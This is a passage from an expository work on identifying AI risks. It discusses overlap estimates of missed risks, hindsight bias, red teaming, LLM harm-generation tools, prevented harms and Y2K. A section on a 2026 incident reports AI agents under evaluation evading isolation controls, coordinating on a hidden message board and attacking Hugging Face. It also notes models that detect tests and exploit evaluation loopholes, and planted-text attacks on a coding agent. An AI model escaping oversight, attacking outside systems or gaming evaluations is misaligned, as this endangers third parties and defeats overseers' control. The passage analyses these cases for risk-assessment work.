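estimated total = (risks on list A × risks on list B) ÷ risks on both lists

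Suppose one team lists 30 risks for the coding agent and another lists 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the risks, the total is 60, because 24 is 40% of 60. Together the teams listed 30 + 24 − 12 = 42, so an estimated 18 risks are on neither list.

Potts and colleagues made this calculation for the clinic, counting partial matches as half and making a small correction for chance. They estimated a total of about 190 risks. The two workshops had listed roughly 110 different ones, so about 80 would still have been missing after eight hours of work by ten people. But the estimate depends on what counts as the same risk. It would be about 260 if only full matches counted, and about 150 if partial matches counted in full. The two researchers who compared the lists initially agreed only moderately about which risks matched.

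The formula also assumes that the teams search independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. In practice, some risks are better known than others. If both teams have taken the same courses and read the same incident reports, both will list the well-known risks, the overlap will be large, and the estimate will be too low.

The coding agent shows how low it can be. Suppose it really has 36 well-known risks and 120 obscure ones. The first team finds two-thirds of the well-known risks and the second team finds half of them, while each finds only one obscure risk in 20. Then:

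first team: 24 + 6 = 30 risks

second team: 18 + 6 = 24 risks

on both lists: 12 well-known risks, and probably no obscure ones

The two lists are the same as before, so the formula still gives 60. But the true total is now 156, and 114 risks are missing instead of 18. Assessors who had only the two lists could not tell which case they were in.

Assessors who work for different employers in different cities aren't necessarily independent. Slovic and colleagues describe a count of articles about 41 causes of death in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, in which the numbers of articles correlated at 0.98. Both papers printed about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease, even though disease kills almost 100 times as many people. Teams in Oregon and Massachusetts would have started with nearly the same picture of what kills people. Two teams that ask the same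 language model for a first draft would have even more in common.

The calculation leaves out unimagined risks, because neither team has any chance of finding them. It also leaves out risks outside a boundary that both teams accept, so the clinic's figure of 190 omits most of the problems with family doctors. The risks it can count are closer to the unheard ones, which somebody in a similar workshop might have raised.

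The formula can also overstate the total. If the developer sends one team to study the agent's tools and the other to study its customers, their lists will have little in common. Teams may also describe the same risk so differently that nobody notices the match. But when two teams with the same scope and similar backgrounds still produce very different lists, many risks are probably missing from both. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that little is missing, since the teams may just have read the same things.

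### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were in internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and then reached outside systems. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the agents were trying to get past a common hacking evaluation.

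Whether anybody foresaw this depends on what "this" is. Here are five descriptions of the same event, from broad to narrow:

| Description of the risk | Had anybody thought of it before the attack? |
|---|---|
| AI makes a serious cyberattack possible | Yes. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, names cyber offence. |
| A developer loses control of a model | Yes. The Code and California's law both cover it. |
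| A model escapes onto the internet | Yes. Koessler and Schuett suggested it in 2023 as the start of a scenario. |
| A model under test gets around the controls that keep it offline | Almost certainly, since OpenAI had built such controls. |
| Hundreds of agents under test organise themselves on a message board and attack another company | Perhaps not before May 2026. By late June, OpenAI's staff knew about the message board. |

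A company could use the first row to claim that it had foreseen the attack, and a critic could use the last to claim that the company hadn't. Neither claim is very useful. An entry has the right level of detail if it would have changed what somebody did. "Cyber offence" leads a developer to test whether its models can hack, and the attack began in such a test. The fourth description leads to isolation, which OpenAI had in place, but it failed. There seems to have been no entry for the next step, covering what staff should do when agents start to cooperate against the controls, and who must then stop the evaluation.

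The scope of ordinary risk reviews may have contributed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A review that begins when a developer prepares a release would never have covered this model or its dangerous use, which was the safety test itself. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a review's scope determines which impacts it emphasises and whom it involves, and they want decision-makers to look beyond a system's intended uses.

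CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A company that divides its risk register between teams might have one team list what outsiders could do with a model's hacking skills and another list the ways a model might pursue the wrong goal. Both lists could be good and still leave out an attack in which a model uses its hacking skills to pursue the wrong goal.

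The behaviour behind the attack began more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop. Teams at OpenAI observed misaligned activity in late May but didn't raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. By the end of June, this was closer to a risk that staff had noticed and dropped than one nobody had imagined. Another brainstorming session in early July wouldn't have helped, but a rule requiring the test to stop after such a finding might have.

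METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) doesn't settle how much OpenAI had anticipated. Two employees of METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They studied what the agents did and why, focusing on the period from 7 to 13 July. To judge the company's foresight, somebody would have to compare the event with the risk register for that evaluation as it stood before the first agent ran.

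### Hindsight bias

Anyone who reads about the alert of 27 June now knows what happened afterwards, which makes the alert look much clearer than it can have looked at the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows it happened. Fischhoff demonstrated it in the 1970s, when people who had learned how a little-known historical conflict ended judged that ending more likely, on the information available beforehand, than people who hadn't learned the outcome. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, which deals with failures of intelligence analysis, adds that critics who know the outcome exaggerate how well they would have done themselves and understate how ambiguous the evidence was.

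Suppose, with invented figures, that one alert in 200 of this kind leads to a serious breach, and that stopping an evaluation costs $100,000 in lost work. The staff on call should stop the evaluation if a breach would cost more than $20 million, because 1/200 × $20 million = $100,000. If they expect a breach to cost $5 million, it is reasonable to let the evaluation run, even though this will lead to a breach once in 200 times. A critic who reads only about that one time will judge the decision as if a breach had been certain, and will find it absurd.

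This is at most a partial defence of the staff. The responders had found agents using a channel of their own to move through the company's network, which is much more specific than an unexplained spike in traffic. Even after allowing generously for hindsight, a reader may think this finding should have stopped the test. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. To judge the decision fairly, it would help to know how many similar findings the staff had investigated that spring and how many had come to nothing.

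An organisation can reduce the bias by giving reviewers the record of the alert up to the moment of the decision, mixed with the records of other alerts that ended harmlessly. It would ask which evaluations they would have stopped, without telling them the outcomes. It would have to do this quickly, or recruit reviewers who haven't heard about the attack, since after an attack this famous almost everyone in the field would recognise the alert.

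Hindsight makes old warnings seem more specific than they were. Someone who wrote in 2025 that AI agents might behave unpredictably will tend to remember it as a prediction of what happened in July 2026. A fair scorer would count only warnings dated before the event, and would decide how specific a warning must be before checking which ones came true.

A well-known incident also affects which risks assessors list next. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains and called them "prisoners of their experience". The floods they had seen recently seemed to limit how large a loss managers thought they should worry about. After July 2026, many developers will presumably add message boards to their risk registers. This is sensible, but they may be no better prepared for agents that coordinate in some other way, or for harms that involve no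 coordination between agents.

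## Aids to assessors' imagination

Assessors who want to look beyond the last famous incident can consult other people, follow a worksheet, attack the system themselves, or ask a language model to suggest harms. Researchers have tested several of these aids, mostly by counting the harms people list. A higher count is hard to interpret, because the extra entries could be risks the assessors would otherwise have missed or the same risks reworded.

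### Affected people and varied panels

A developer can invite people the system will affect to help identify risks. For the coding agent, these might include the volunteers who maintain free packages. They would know how readily a tired maintainer hands over a project to a helpful stranger.

In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and colleagues tried a version of this for generative AI in the news by asking different groups of stakeholders to write scenarios. The scenarios included new kinds of impact, and the groups differed in the harms and remedies they described. Because a story needs characters with intentions, the researchers could also see whom the writers expected to cause each harm. The study is good evidence that the choice of participants changes the list of impacts, but the new impacts are not necessarily likely or serious.

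A panel can be varied without including anyone the system has affected. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) had 98 crowd workers imagine themselves in situations such as being wrongly rejected for a job by a hiring system. Only 15% of those who answered a question about their own experience believed an AI system had ever harmed them. The format can also limit what participants contribute. In *ECHO* (2025), participants pick up to two harms for each short story from a multiple-choice list, so they can't add one the researchers left out.

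### Prompts and worksheets

In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began asking authors to discuss harmful uses of their work and the consequences of failure. For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read 35 of the accepted papers. Some authors treated "harm" as anything that might hold back the technology, and others left the subject to whoever would use their work. One team wrote that a failure of its method would confuse engineers but have no negative ethical or social consequences.

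The request alone evidently didn't help these authors much. Boyarskaya and colleagues also have doubts about checklists, which tend to be general and can narrow people's idea of what counts as harm. They would rather researchers ask who could be affected (including people who never use the system), how much control the people affected have, and in what circumstances harm would occur. They did not test whether these questions help.

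*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an abundance of templates for this kind of reflection. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) used a worksheet as the baseline when testing their own tool. Their 42 participants, recruited at Google, first spent ten minutes listing the possible harms of a feature that summarises emails. Each then used one of three aids on a different feature, and finally listed the harms of a feature that summarises articles, without help.

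The worksheet combined Microsoft's questions about stakeholders with a list of 20 kinds of harm. The 14 people who used it named 0.14 fewer harms on average afterward than before. Wang and colleagues suspect that it tired some of them out. But more of them now considered high-stakes uses and people affected indirectly, so the worksheet may have improved their lists even though they named slightly fewer harms.

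### Red teaming and bug bounties

Red teamers try to make a system cause harm, and in an open-ended exercise they choose both the harm and the method. The developer of the coding agent could give five testers a week with the agent and a copy of a typical customer's set-up, and ask them for anything that would make the customer angry. The main advantage of this over a workshop is that testers can discover problems they hadn't imagined. A tester who planted a hostile package would see the automated tests run it, even if she had never thought about the order of tests and review.

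In a bug bounty, the developer invites outsiders to look for problems and pays for each one it confirms. Outsiders bring skills and habits that the developer's staff may lack, and because they have to demonstrate a problem, the developer should receive fewer unfounded warnings. But people look for the problems that earn payment. If the bounty covers only password theft, participants have little reason to report that the agent recommends the same obscure package to every customer. A tester with one repository would also find it hard to demonstrate what happens when 900 companies install that package.

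The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how well red teaming identifies new risks. A team that gets past the package check in fifty ways has learned a lot about that safeguard, but CA-07 already covers the risk. To see what red teaming adds to risk identification, the developer has to compare the findings with the register as it stood before the exercise.

Failing to find any risks is weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A red team could also miss problems if the agent behaves more carefully in a repository that looks artificial.

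### Language models that propose harms

*AHA!*, an early system of this kind, builds a grid of affected people and types of error, and turns each cell into an unfinished story about someone the error may harm. Crowd workers and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, completed the stories for five uses of AI, including hiring and medical diagnosis. They produced 4,113 answers, which the researchers sorted into more than 50 types of harm. The researchers judged 7% of the answers to be meaningless.

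For the hiring system, the crowd's answers included an average of 11.1 types of harm per affected group, GPT-3's included 10.9, and the two combined included 13.6. The combined list was longer in all five cases, and Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people and the model together identify more diverse harms than either alone. But the combined list drew on six answers to each story, while the separate lists drew on only three. Answers from three more crowd workers would also have lengthened the crowd's list, so a fair test would compare the combined list with six answers from people alone.

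The better evidence for combining the two sources is that they emphasised different kinds of harm. GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities, while the crowd wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotypes. Nine professionals who reviewed the lists also found harms that they believed they would not have thought of. Their belief carries some weight, because hindsight bias would tend to make them think they would have thought of those harms themselves.

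While a developer writes instructions for a language model, Farsight shows news reports about related incidents and a model's suggestions of possible uses, affected people and harms. After using it, participants in the experiment described above named 2.4 more harms on their own than before, and those who had used a simpler version named 3.0 more. These results are more convincing than a count of harms listed with the tool open, because participants no longer had a model to supply the text. More of them also started from how people would use a feature, whereas before most had started from how it might fail.

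It is much less clear whether the harms they named were more likely or more severe. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the harms on both, and the averages did not change significantly. If the scores were reliable, naming more harms with the same average severity would mean naming a greater number of serious ones. But the raters hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Scores this noisy could hide a real improvement or decline.

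Some later systems draw on records of past harm. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* fine-tunes language models on news reports about AI and assesses their output for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. A model could do well on all four criteria by restating a familiar harm in clear English. It would probably also pick up newspapers' tendency to cover homicide more than disease.

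In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) match new products with past incidents. Their system compares a product's features, such as its users and technology, with those of 2,034 incidents and returns the five it scores as most relevant. A language model then describes how something similar might happen with the new product. To train the system, they had GPT-4o rate how relevant particular incidents were to particular products.

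In another comparison, a language model rated the system's choices above those of a generic baseline 86.2% of the time, and people checked a sample of its ratings. Tang and colleagues then watched 21 people use the system and added features that the users considered important, such as existing safeguards. The preference rate rose to 91.4%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the team had also revised the judging criteria. Both figures mainly measure how relevant a language model rated the incidents.

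### What the models leave out

A language model can suggest harms that haven't happened yet, unlike a collection of incidents, but it was trained on what people had already written. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the concern that biases in the training data may carry over into the harms a model suggests.

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison with human lists. The study used the Futures Wheel, in which participants write down what a product would lead to, then what each of those consequences would lead to, for three rounds. The products were a chatbot companion, a talking soft toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app for arranging assisted death. Six AI agents did the same exercise as 42 experts and 42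 laypeople. The agents all ran on one language model but had different attitudes, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic".

| Who made the list | Different risks per product |
|---|---|
| 24 experts without AI | 7–17 |
| 24 laypeople without AI | 14–20 |
| 18 experts with optional AI help | 23–32 |
| 18 laypeople with optional AI help | 13–23 |
| AI agents | 27–47 |

Experts listed many more risks with AI help, but laypeople listed about as many with it as without it. Other experts judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic, meaning roughly that they could spread through society, and usually a far smaller share of the risks people listed. But the agents had been given a definition of systemic consequences and asked to list them, and phrases like "market volatility" sound systemic for any product. The risks people listed scored higher for likelihood and severity.

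The agents' lists also contain fewer distinct risks than their length suggests. At least three of the 21 risks that Fröhling and colleagues print for the chatbot companion amount to the same prediction, that worsening mental health will overload health services. When they checked their procedure for removing duplicates on one list of 27 risks, they found that it had removed only two.

For the chatbot companion, which is already widely used, the agents mainly produced risks that researchers had already documented. Fröhling and colleagues believe the agents found underexplored risks for the griefbot and the death app. The expert raters were less impressed, and gave even the griefbot risks, the most novel of the four sets, an average of 2.99 out of 5 for novelty.

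Seven specialists then reviewed the agents' lists for the three less mature products. They found the lists broad, and one had never thought of some of the risks in that form, but they still added 19 risks. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that somebody was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would ever find out. The specialists also mentioned the electronic waste from millions of discarded toys.

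The omission of the waste reflects a wider gap, since environmental harms were almost entirely missing from the output of all three language models that Fröhling and colleagues tried. GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini about 81, but both had this gap. With GPT-4.1 mini, which they used for the main study, the number of different risks stopped growing after about 20 runs. These results suggest that running the same model again, or using a larger one, can produce much more text without filling the gap, though newer models may do better.

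The human participants also missed some risks, as their lists contained no political or economic ones. People and models seem to make up for some of each other's omissions, so a developer who replaced the workshop with a language model would lose part of the benefit.

Assessors would also do better to write their own list of harms before they look at the model's. The professionals who reviewed *AHA!* disagreed about whether assessors should consult such a tool at the start or use it to check their own work. The experiment with the car that won't start favours using it as a check, because people who saw an incomplete list failed to notice most of what was missing.

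### The cost of longer lists

Several of the same professionals pointed out that a tool like *AHA!* replaces the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing those it generates. At five minutes per entry, a list of 240 risks takes 20 hours to review. Reviewers who have just dismissed thirty silly entries may dismiss the next one too quickly.

Defenders of long lists can reply that assessors should collect every suggestion first and rank the entries afterwards, because a silly entry takes up a few minutes, while nobody can rank a risk that isn't on the list. This is a good reply if the ranking is accurate, but an inaccurate ranking can make the longer list worse than the shorter one.

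Suppose a workshop lists 40 risks for the coding agent, of which 10 are serious, and a language model adds 200 more, of which 5 are serious. A quick screening passes 80% of the serious risks and 20% of the others, and the team has time to investigate 20 of those that pass. (These figures are invented.)

workshop only: 8 serious + 6 others = 14 pass, and the team investigates all 8 serious ones

workshop and model: 12 serious + 45 others = 57 pass, and the team investigates 20, of which about 4 are serious

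The longer list contains 50% more serious risks than the workshop's list, but the team investigates only half as many serious ones as it would with the workshop alone. The model helps if the screening passes fewer than 8% of the entries that aren't serious. At 5%, the team would investigate about 10 serious risks, two more than with the workshop alone.

Screening that accurate may be hard to achieve. The raters in the Farsight study had experience in responsible AI and knew which feature each harm belonged to. Their likelihood and severity scores still agreed little better than chance, so a ranking based on them would be close to random.

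Simpler questions may work better. The specialists in the study by Fröhling and colleagues set some risks aside because those risks would apply to any AI system, and one specialist gave data breaches as an example. A breach can still be serious, so instead of simply deleting the entry, a reviewer could ask for a version that says which data would leak, how, and who would be hurt. If nobody can write one, the entry probably isn't worth investigating yet.

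### Whether the listed harms later happen

The tests of *AHA!*, Farsight, RiskLens and the Futures Wheel agents did not check whether any of the listed harms later occurred. Tang and colleagues came closest in form, because they tested their system on products from a later twenty-month period. But they checked only whether the past incidents it recommended were relevant to those products, not whether similar incidents followed.

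The missing evidence is a case in which assessors with an aid named a specific harm, comparable assessors without it did not, and the harm then happened. To look for such cases, researchers could randomly assign assessors to work with or without an aid on products about to be released, and keep dated copies of their lists of harms. A few years later, people who didn't know which group wrote each list would compare the lists with recorded incidents. Older products would be less suitable because the assessors might already know what had gone wrong, and the language model's training data might include it.

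The researchers would have to decide in advance how specific a match must be. They would also have to adjust for the length of each list, since a list of 240 risks will match more incidents by chance than a list of 40. To collect enough serious incidents, they would need to study many products or wait a long time.

Developers read assessors' lists of risks to prevent the harms on them. If an assessor using an aid warns about planted text and the developer blocks it, no customer loses a password, and a study that compares the lists with later harms would count the warning as a false alarm. The researchers could avoid this by hiding the lists from the developer, but then they would have to let customers suffer harms that assessors had predicted.

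## Prevented harms and why they go unobserved

Warnings that developers act on are hard to score, and the difficulty begins with what it means to prevent something.

### Two outcomes of one situation

A prevented harm is one that would have occurred without a given safeguard and did not occur with it. The definition compares two outcomes of the same situation. Suppose that on a Tuesday in March the coding agent reads a page with planted text while working for one customer. Let Y₁ be 1 if harm follows when the customer's package check is on, and 0 if it doesn't. Let Y₀ be the same for when the check is off. There are four possibilities:

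| | Harm without the check (Y₀ = 1) | No harm without the check (Y₀ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No harm with the check (Y₁ = 0) | The check prevents a harm | The check makes no difference |
| Harm with the check (Y₁ = 1) | The check fails | The check causes a harm |

The check was either on or off that Tuesday, so the customer can learn Y₁ or Y₀ but never both. If the check was on and nothing happened, the customer is in the top row and can't tell which cell. (The bottom right cell may look odd, but an engineer who would have read the change carefully might approve it unread because the check had passed it.)

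The definition also depends on which safeguard we imagine removing. In the earlier fault tree for CA-07, planted text leads to 2 hostile changes a month, the check misses one in five, and the engineer misses one in four. If the engineer is equally careful with and without the check, the monthly harms are:

both safeguards: 2 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.1

engineer only: 2 × 1/4 = 0.5

check only: 2 × 1/5 = 0.4

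neither: 2

The check prevents 0.4 harms a month that the engineer would miss, and the engineer prevents 0.3 that the check would miss. Either safeguard would stop another 1.2 on its own, so together they prevent 1.9. Two managers who each assess one safeguard will therefore see only a small benefit from it. If both then remove their safeguards to save money, customers will suffer all 1.9 harms a month.

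### Cases that look similar

Several other things can happen to the coding agent's customers that people might confuse with a prevented harm:

| Case | Example | What people can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented harm | The developer keeps the agent off unfamiliar sites, one of which would have led it to install a hostile package. | Nothing |
| Near miss | The agent adds a hostile package and the engineer rejects it. | An event that stopped short of harm |
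| Delayed harm | The customer blocks the package, but the block expires and the agent installs it a year later. | Nothing, until the following year |
| Displaced harm | The attacker gives up on this agent and robs a competitor's customers. | Harm, but in somebody else's records |
| False alarm | Nobody had planted any text. | Nothing |

People can record a near miss because it is an event, but they have to infer a prevented harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the safeguard. One incident can be both. But if the package in the second row would have crashed before it copied any passwords, the engineer had a near miss and did not prevent any harm.

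Because safeguards can delay or displace harms, the number of harms prevented depends on the period we look at and whose harms we count. A harm delayed until the second year counts as prevented over one year but not over two. A harm displaced elsewhere counts as prevented for the developer, even though society as a whole has gained nothing.

### The preparedness paradox and its neighbours

The preparedness paradox is the mistake of concluding that a danger was small because the damage was small, when preparation kept it small. Someone who cites the paradox to defend an expensive safeguard assumes that the danger was real, which is the point in dispute. If there had been no real danger, the damage would also have been small, and people would have been correct to dismiss the danger.

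During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people called this mistake the prevention paradox, a name that already had another meaning. In 1981 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described how most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. For example, most children with Down's syndrome are born to younger mothers, even though the risk is higher for older mothers.

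The same could be true of the coding agent. Suppose 50 careless customers each have a 10% chance of a theft in a given year and 950 careful ones each have a 1% chance. We should expect 5 thefts among the careless customers and 9.5 among the careful ones. Anyone can count the thefts in each group. But in any one year, a safeguard for all 1,000 customers would be useless to 99 out of 100 careful customers, and they may well conclude that they never needed it.

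A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that doesn't come true because people act on it. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that God will destroy their city, but they repent and God spares it. The preparedness paradox is about what people believe after a harm is prevented, and either can occur without the other. If the people of Nineveh believe their repentance saved the city, they haven't misjudged the danger. If engineers raise a levee as routine maintenance, without predicting a flood, residents may still come to believe that the district never floods.

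### An argument about risk reviews

These ideas lead to an argument that the absence of harm tells us nothing about the quality of a risk review:

1. A risk review succeeds when it leads to safeguards that avert harm.
2. Nobody observes a harm that a safeguard averted.
3. Nobody observes a harm that was never coming.
4. Therefore, the absence of harm cannot distinguish a good review from a needless one.

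Premise 1 is too narrow, because a good review may not prevent any harm. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of losing $100 million, and a $1 million safeguard would remove that risk. The expected loss is $5 million, so the developer should buy the safeguard, even though 19 times out of 20 it will turn out not to have been needed. A review can also succeed by showing that a feared hazard is trivial, which saves the cost of a safeguard. We could instead say that a review succeeds when it leads to sensible decisions, given what the assessors could have known. The absence of harm would still not show that a review had succeeded, because a year without harm may also follow a foolish decision.

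Critics of premise 2 can point out that people sometimes come close to observing an averted harm. For example, a tester can install the hostile package on an isolated copy of the customer's system and watch it copy the passwords. Such a test is evidence about Y₀, but it can only partly replace the missing observation, because it doesn't show whether an attacker would have sent the package or whether somebody would have removed it within minutes.

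Premise 3 is true, but people can sometimes show in other ways that no harm was coming. If an agent has no internet connection, a web page can't influence it, so a filter for planted web text is unnecessary regardless of what happens during the year. This reasoning requires knowing how the harm would come about. It works well when the agent is disconnected, but badly when the harm depends on a language model whose behaviour nobody fully understands.

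The conclusion is also slightly too strong. Safeguards sometimes fail, so a harm-free year is a little more likely if there was never any danger than if there was a danger and the review was good. The absence of harm is therefore some evidence that the review was needless, and we can calculate how much.

### What a quiet period is worth

Suppose a developer has guarded against a hazard, and a year passes without harm. The hazard may have been unreal, in which case a quiet year was certain. It may have been real and the safeguards effective, in which case a quiet year had a probability of 0.95. Or the safeguards may have been useless and the developer lucky, with a probability of 0.5. If all three explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

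| Explanation | Before | Probability of a quiet year | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard was unreal | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2.45 = 0.41 |
| The safeguards worked | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.95/2.45 = 0.39 |
| The developer was lucky | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5/2.45 = 0.20 |

(2.45 is the sum of the three probabilities in the third column.)

The quiet year has made luck less plausible, but it has barely separated the two explanations people argue about, that the hazard is unreal and that the safeguards work. Ten quiet years would nearly eliminate luck, leaving a probability of 0.63 that the hazard is unreal and 0.37 that the safeguards work. A long quiet period therefore slowly shifts the evidence toward an unreal hazard, even if the safeguards work. A single bad year is far more informative, since it would rule out an unreal hazard and raise the probability that the safeguards are useless to 0.91.

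Quiet months can also put an upper limit on the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If harm has a probability p each month, independently of other months, the chance of twelve quiet months is (1 − p)¹². This equals 5% when p is about 22%:

(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

At 95% confidence, twelve harm-free months rule out only a monthly probability of harm above about 22%. In CA-07 the developer tolerates one harm a year, or about 8% a month, and would need roughly three harm-free years to show that it meets this limit. Ruling out a monthly probability above 1% would take about 25 years, and no version of the agent will be in use that long. Watching many customers at once helps only if their risks are independent. If 900 companies all use the same time-zone package, they provide little more evidence than one company.

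Safeguards also distort any comparison between a list of risks and later events. Suppose there are ten real hazards, each with a 0.5 probability of causing harm if unguarded and 0.05 if guarded. A team lists eight of them, and the developer guards those eight:

expected harms on the list: 8 × 0.05 = 0.4

expected harms not on the list: 2 × 0.5 = 1.0

share on the list: 0.4 ÷ 1.4 = 29%

The team's coverage was 80%, but only about 29% of the expected harms are on its list. If the developer had ignored the list and guarded against nothing, that share would have been 4 ÷ 5 = 80%, but customers could have expected 5 harms instead of 1.4. Better safeguards would lower the share further, to 7% if they cut the probability of each guarded risk to 0.01. A journalist could then accurately report that the assessors had failed to foresee nearly everything that went wrong.

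### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the usual example of a predicted disaster that may have been prevented or may never have been a real threat. Programmers had long saved space by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on the problem run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, says the evidence for them is poor. When the date came, there were many small failures but no disaster.

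Thomas led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, so he had an interest in the work having been worthwhile. But his best evidence comes from organisations that set their clocks forward to see what would happen, so it doesn't depend on his judgment. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers didn't recognise the date and shut down the reactor.

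Two aluminium plants offer an even closer comparison between a harm that happened and one that was prevented. Both ran software that subtracted the number of the day from 366 and couldn't handle a result of zero. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the software shut down one plant and damaged equipment. Staff at the sister plant in Tasmania heard about the failure in time, overrode the software by hand and avoided the loss. This is good evidence that date errors could do expensive damage, though this error involved a leap year rather than a year stored as two digits.

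Some faults also remained after the repairs. From January 2000, a laboratory system in nine British hospitals got women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect Down's syndrome screening results.

Sceptics of the Y2K repairs cite countries and businesses that did little and had no serious trouble. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. Many small businesses in the United States had not prepared either. Quiggin, an economist, had published his doubts in 1999, so they were not hindsight. He accepts that the bug existed, but thinks most organisations should have repaired a few critical systems and fixed the others when they failed.

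The absence of major Y2K failures abroad contradicted an official warning. In September 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that a US Senate committee was particularly concerned about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. If the danger had been as great as the committee feared, and preparation had been the only way to avert it, the countries that prepared least should have suffered most.

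Defenders of Y2K spending reply that Italy did prepare. After the event, the Italian government was said to have spent £1.6 million, but the journalist Goodwin reports in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* that this covered only the running cost of the co-ordination office. Nobody had counted each country's computer systems, so one estimate compared spending per telephone line instead. It found that Italy spent $97 per line, about half the $195 spent in the United States.

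Bulgaria is a better example for the sceptics. On the same index it spent $2, compared with $318 in Sweden, according to the UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000). The center maintains that the real range of spending is much narrower than it appears, which is hard to accept when its own figures differ by a factor of 159. It is more persuasive when it explains the gap by noting that the price of repairing a line of business software fell from between $1 and $2 in 1996 to a few cents, and that late starters could learn from others which equipment was safe to ignore.

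Quiggin answers that, in that case, Australia should have waited too. This is a fair criticism of any one country's policy, but countries could not all have waited, because somebody had to build the cheap tools and find out which equipment was safe.

The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Quiggin finds this explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He also argues that if old software was the danger, less advanced countries should have had more trouble.

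Some apparent successes in fixing the Y2K bug only delayed it. Goodwin reports that organisations in Russia and elsewhere set their clocks back to an earlier year. Many programmers in richer countries kept two-digit years and had the software treat, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, which postponed the same error to 2020. Thomas warned in 2017 that nobody knew how many such systems were still running.

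The records of failures are also poor. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, notes that neither companies nor countries had any incentive to report problems. On the official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News. Many small failures, such as wrong invoices, could therefore have gone unreported, but a national power cut would have been very hard to hide.

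The sceptics' strongest case concerns embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and production lines. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Thomas agrees that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to some extent. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to replace it. The Senate committee still judged the spending necessary, given the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999.

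Quiggin's argument from the absence of critical Y2K failures in 1999 is weaker than he thinks. Gartner, a research firm, had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur that year, as systems began to handle later dates. Since no critical system failed, Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. But a year with no failures is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number as high as 3. On Gartner's proportions, that would mean between 5 and 6 expected critical failures in 2000. Whether this would have been tolerable depends on which systems failed.

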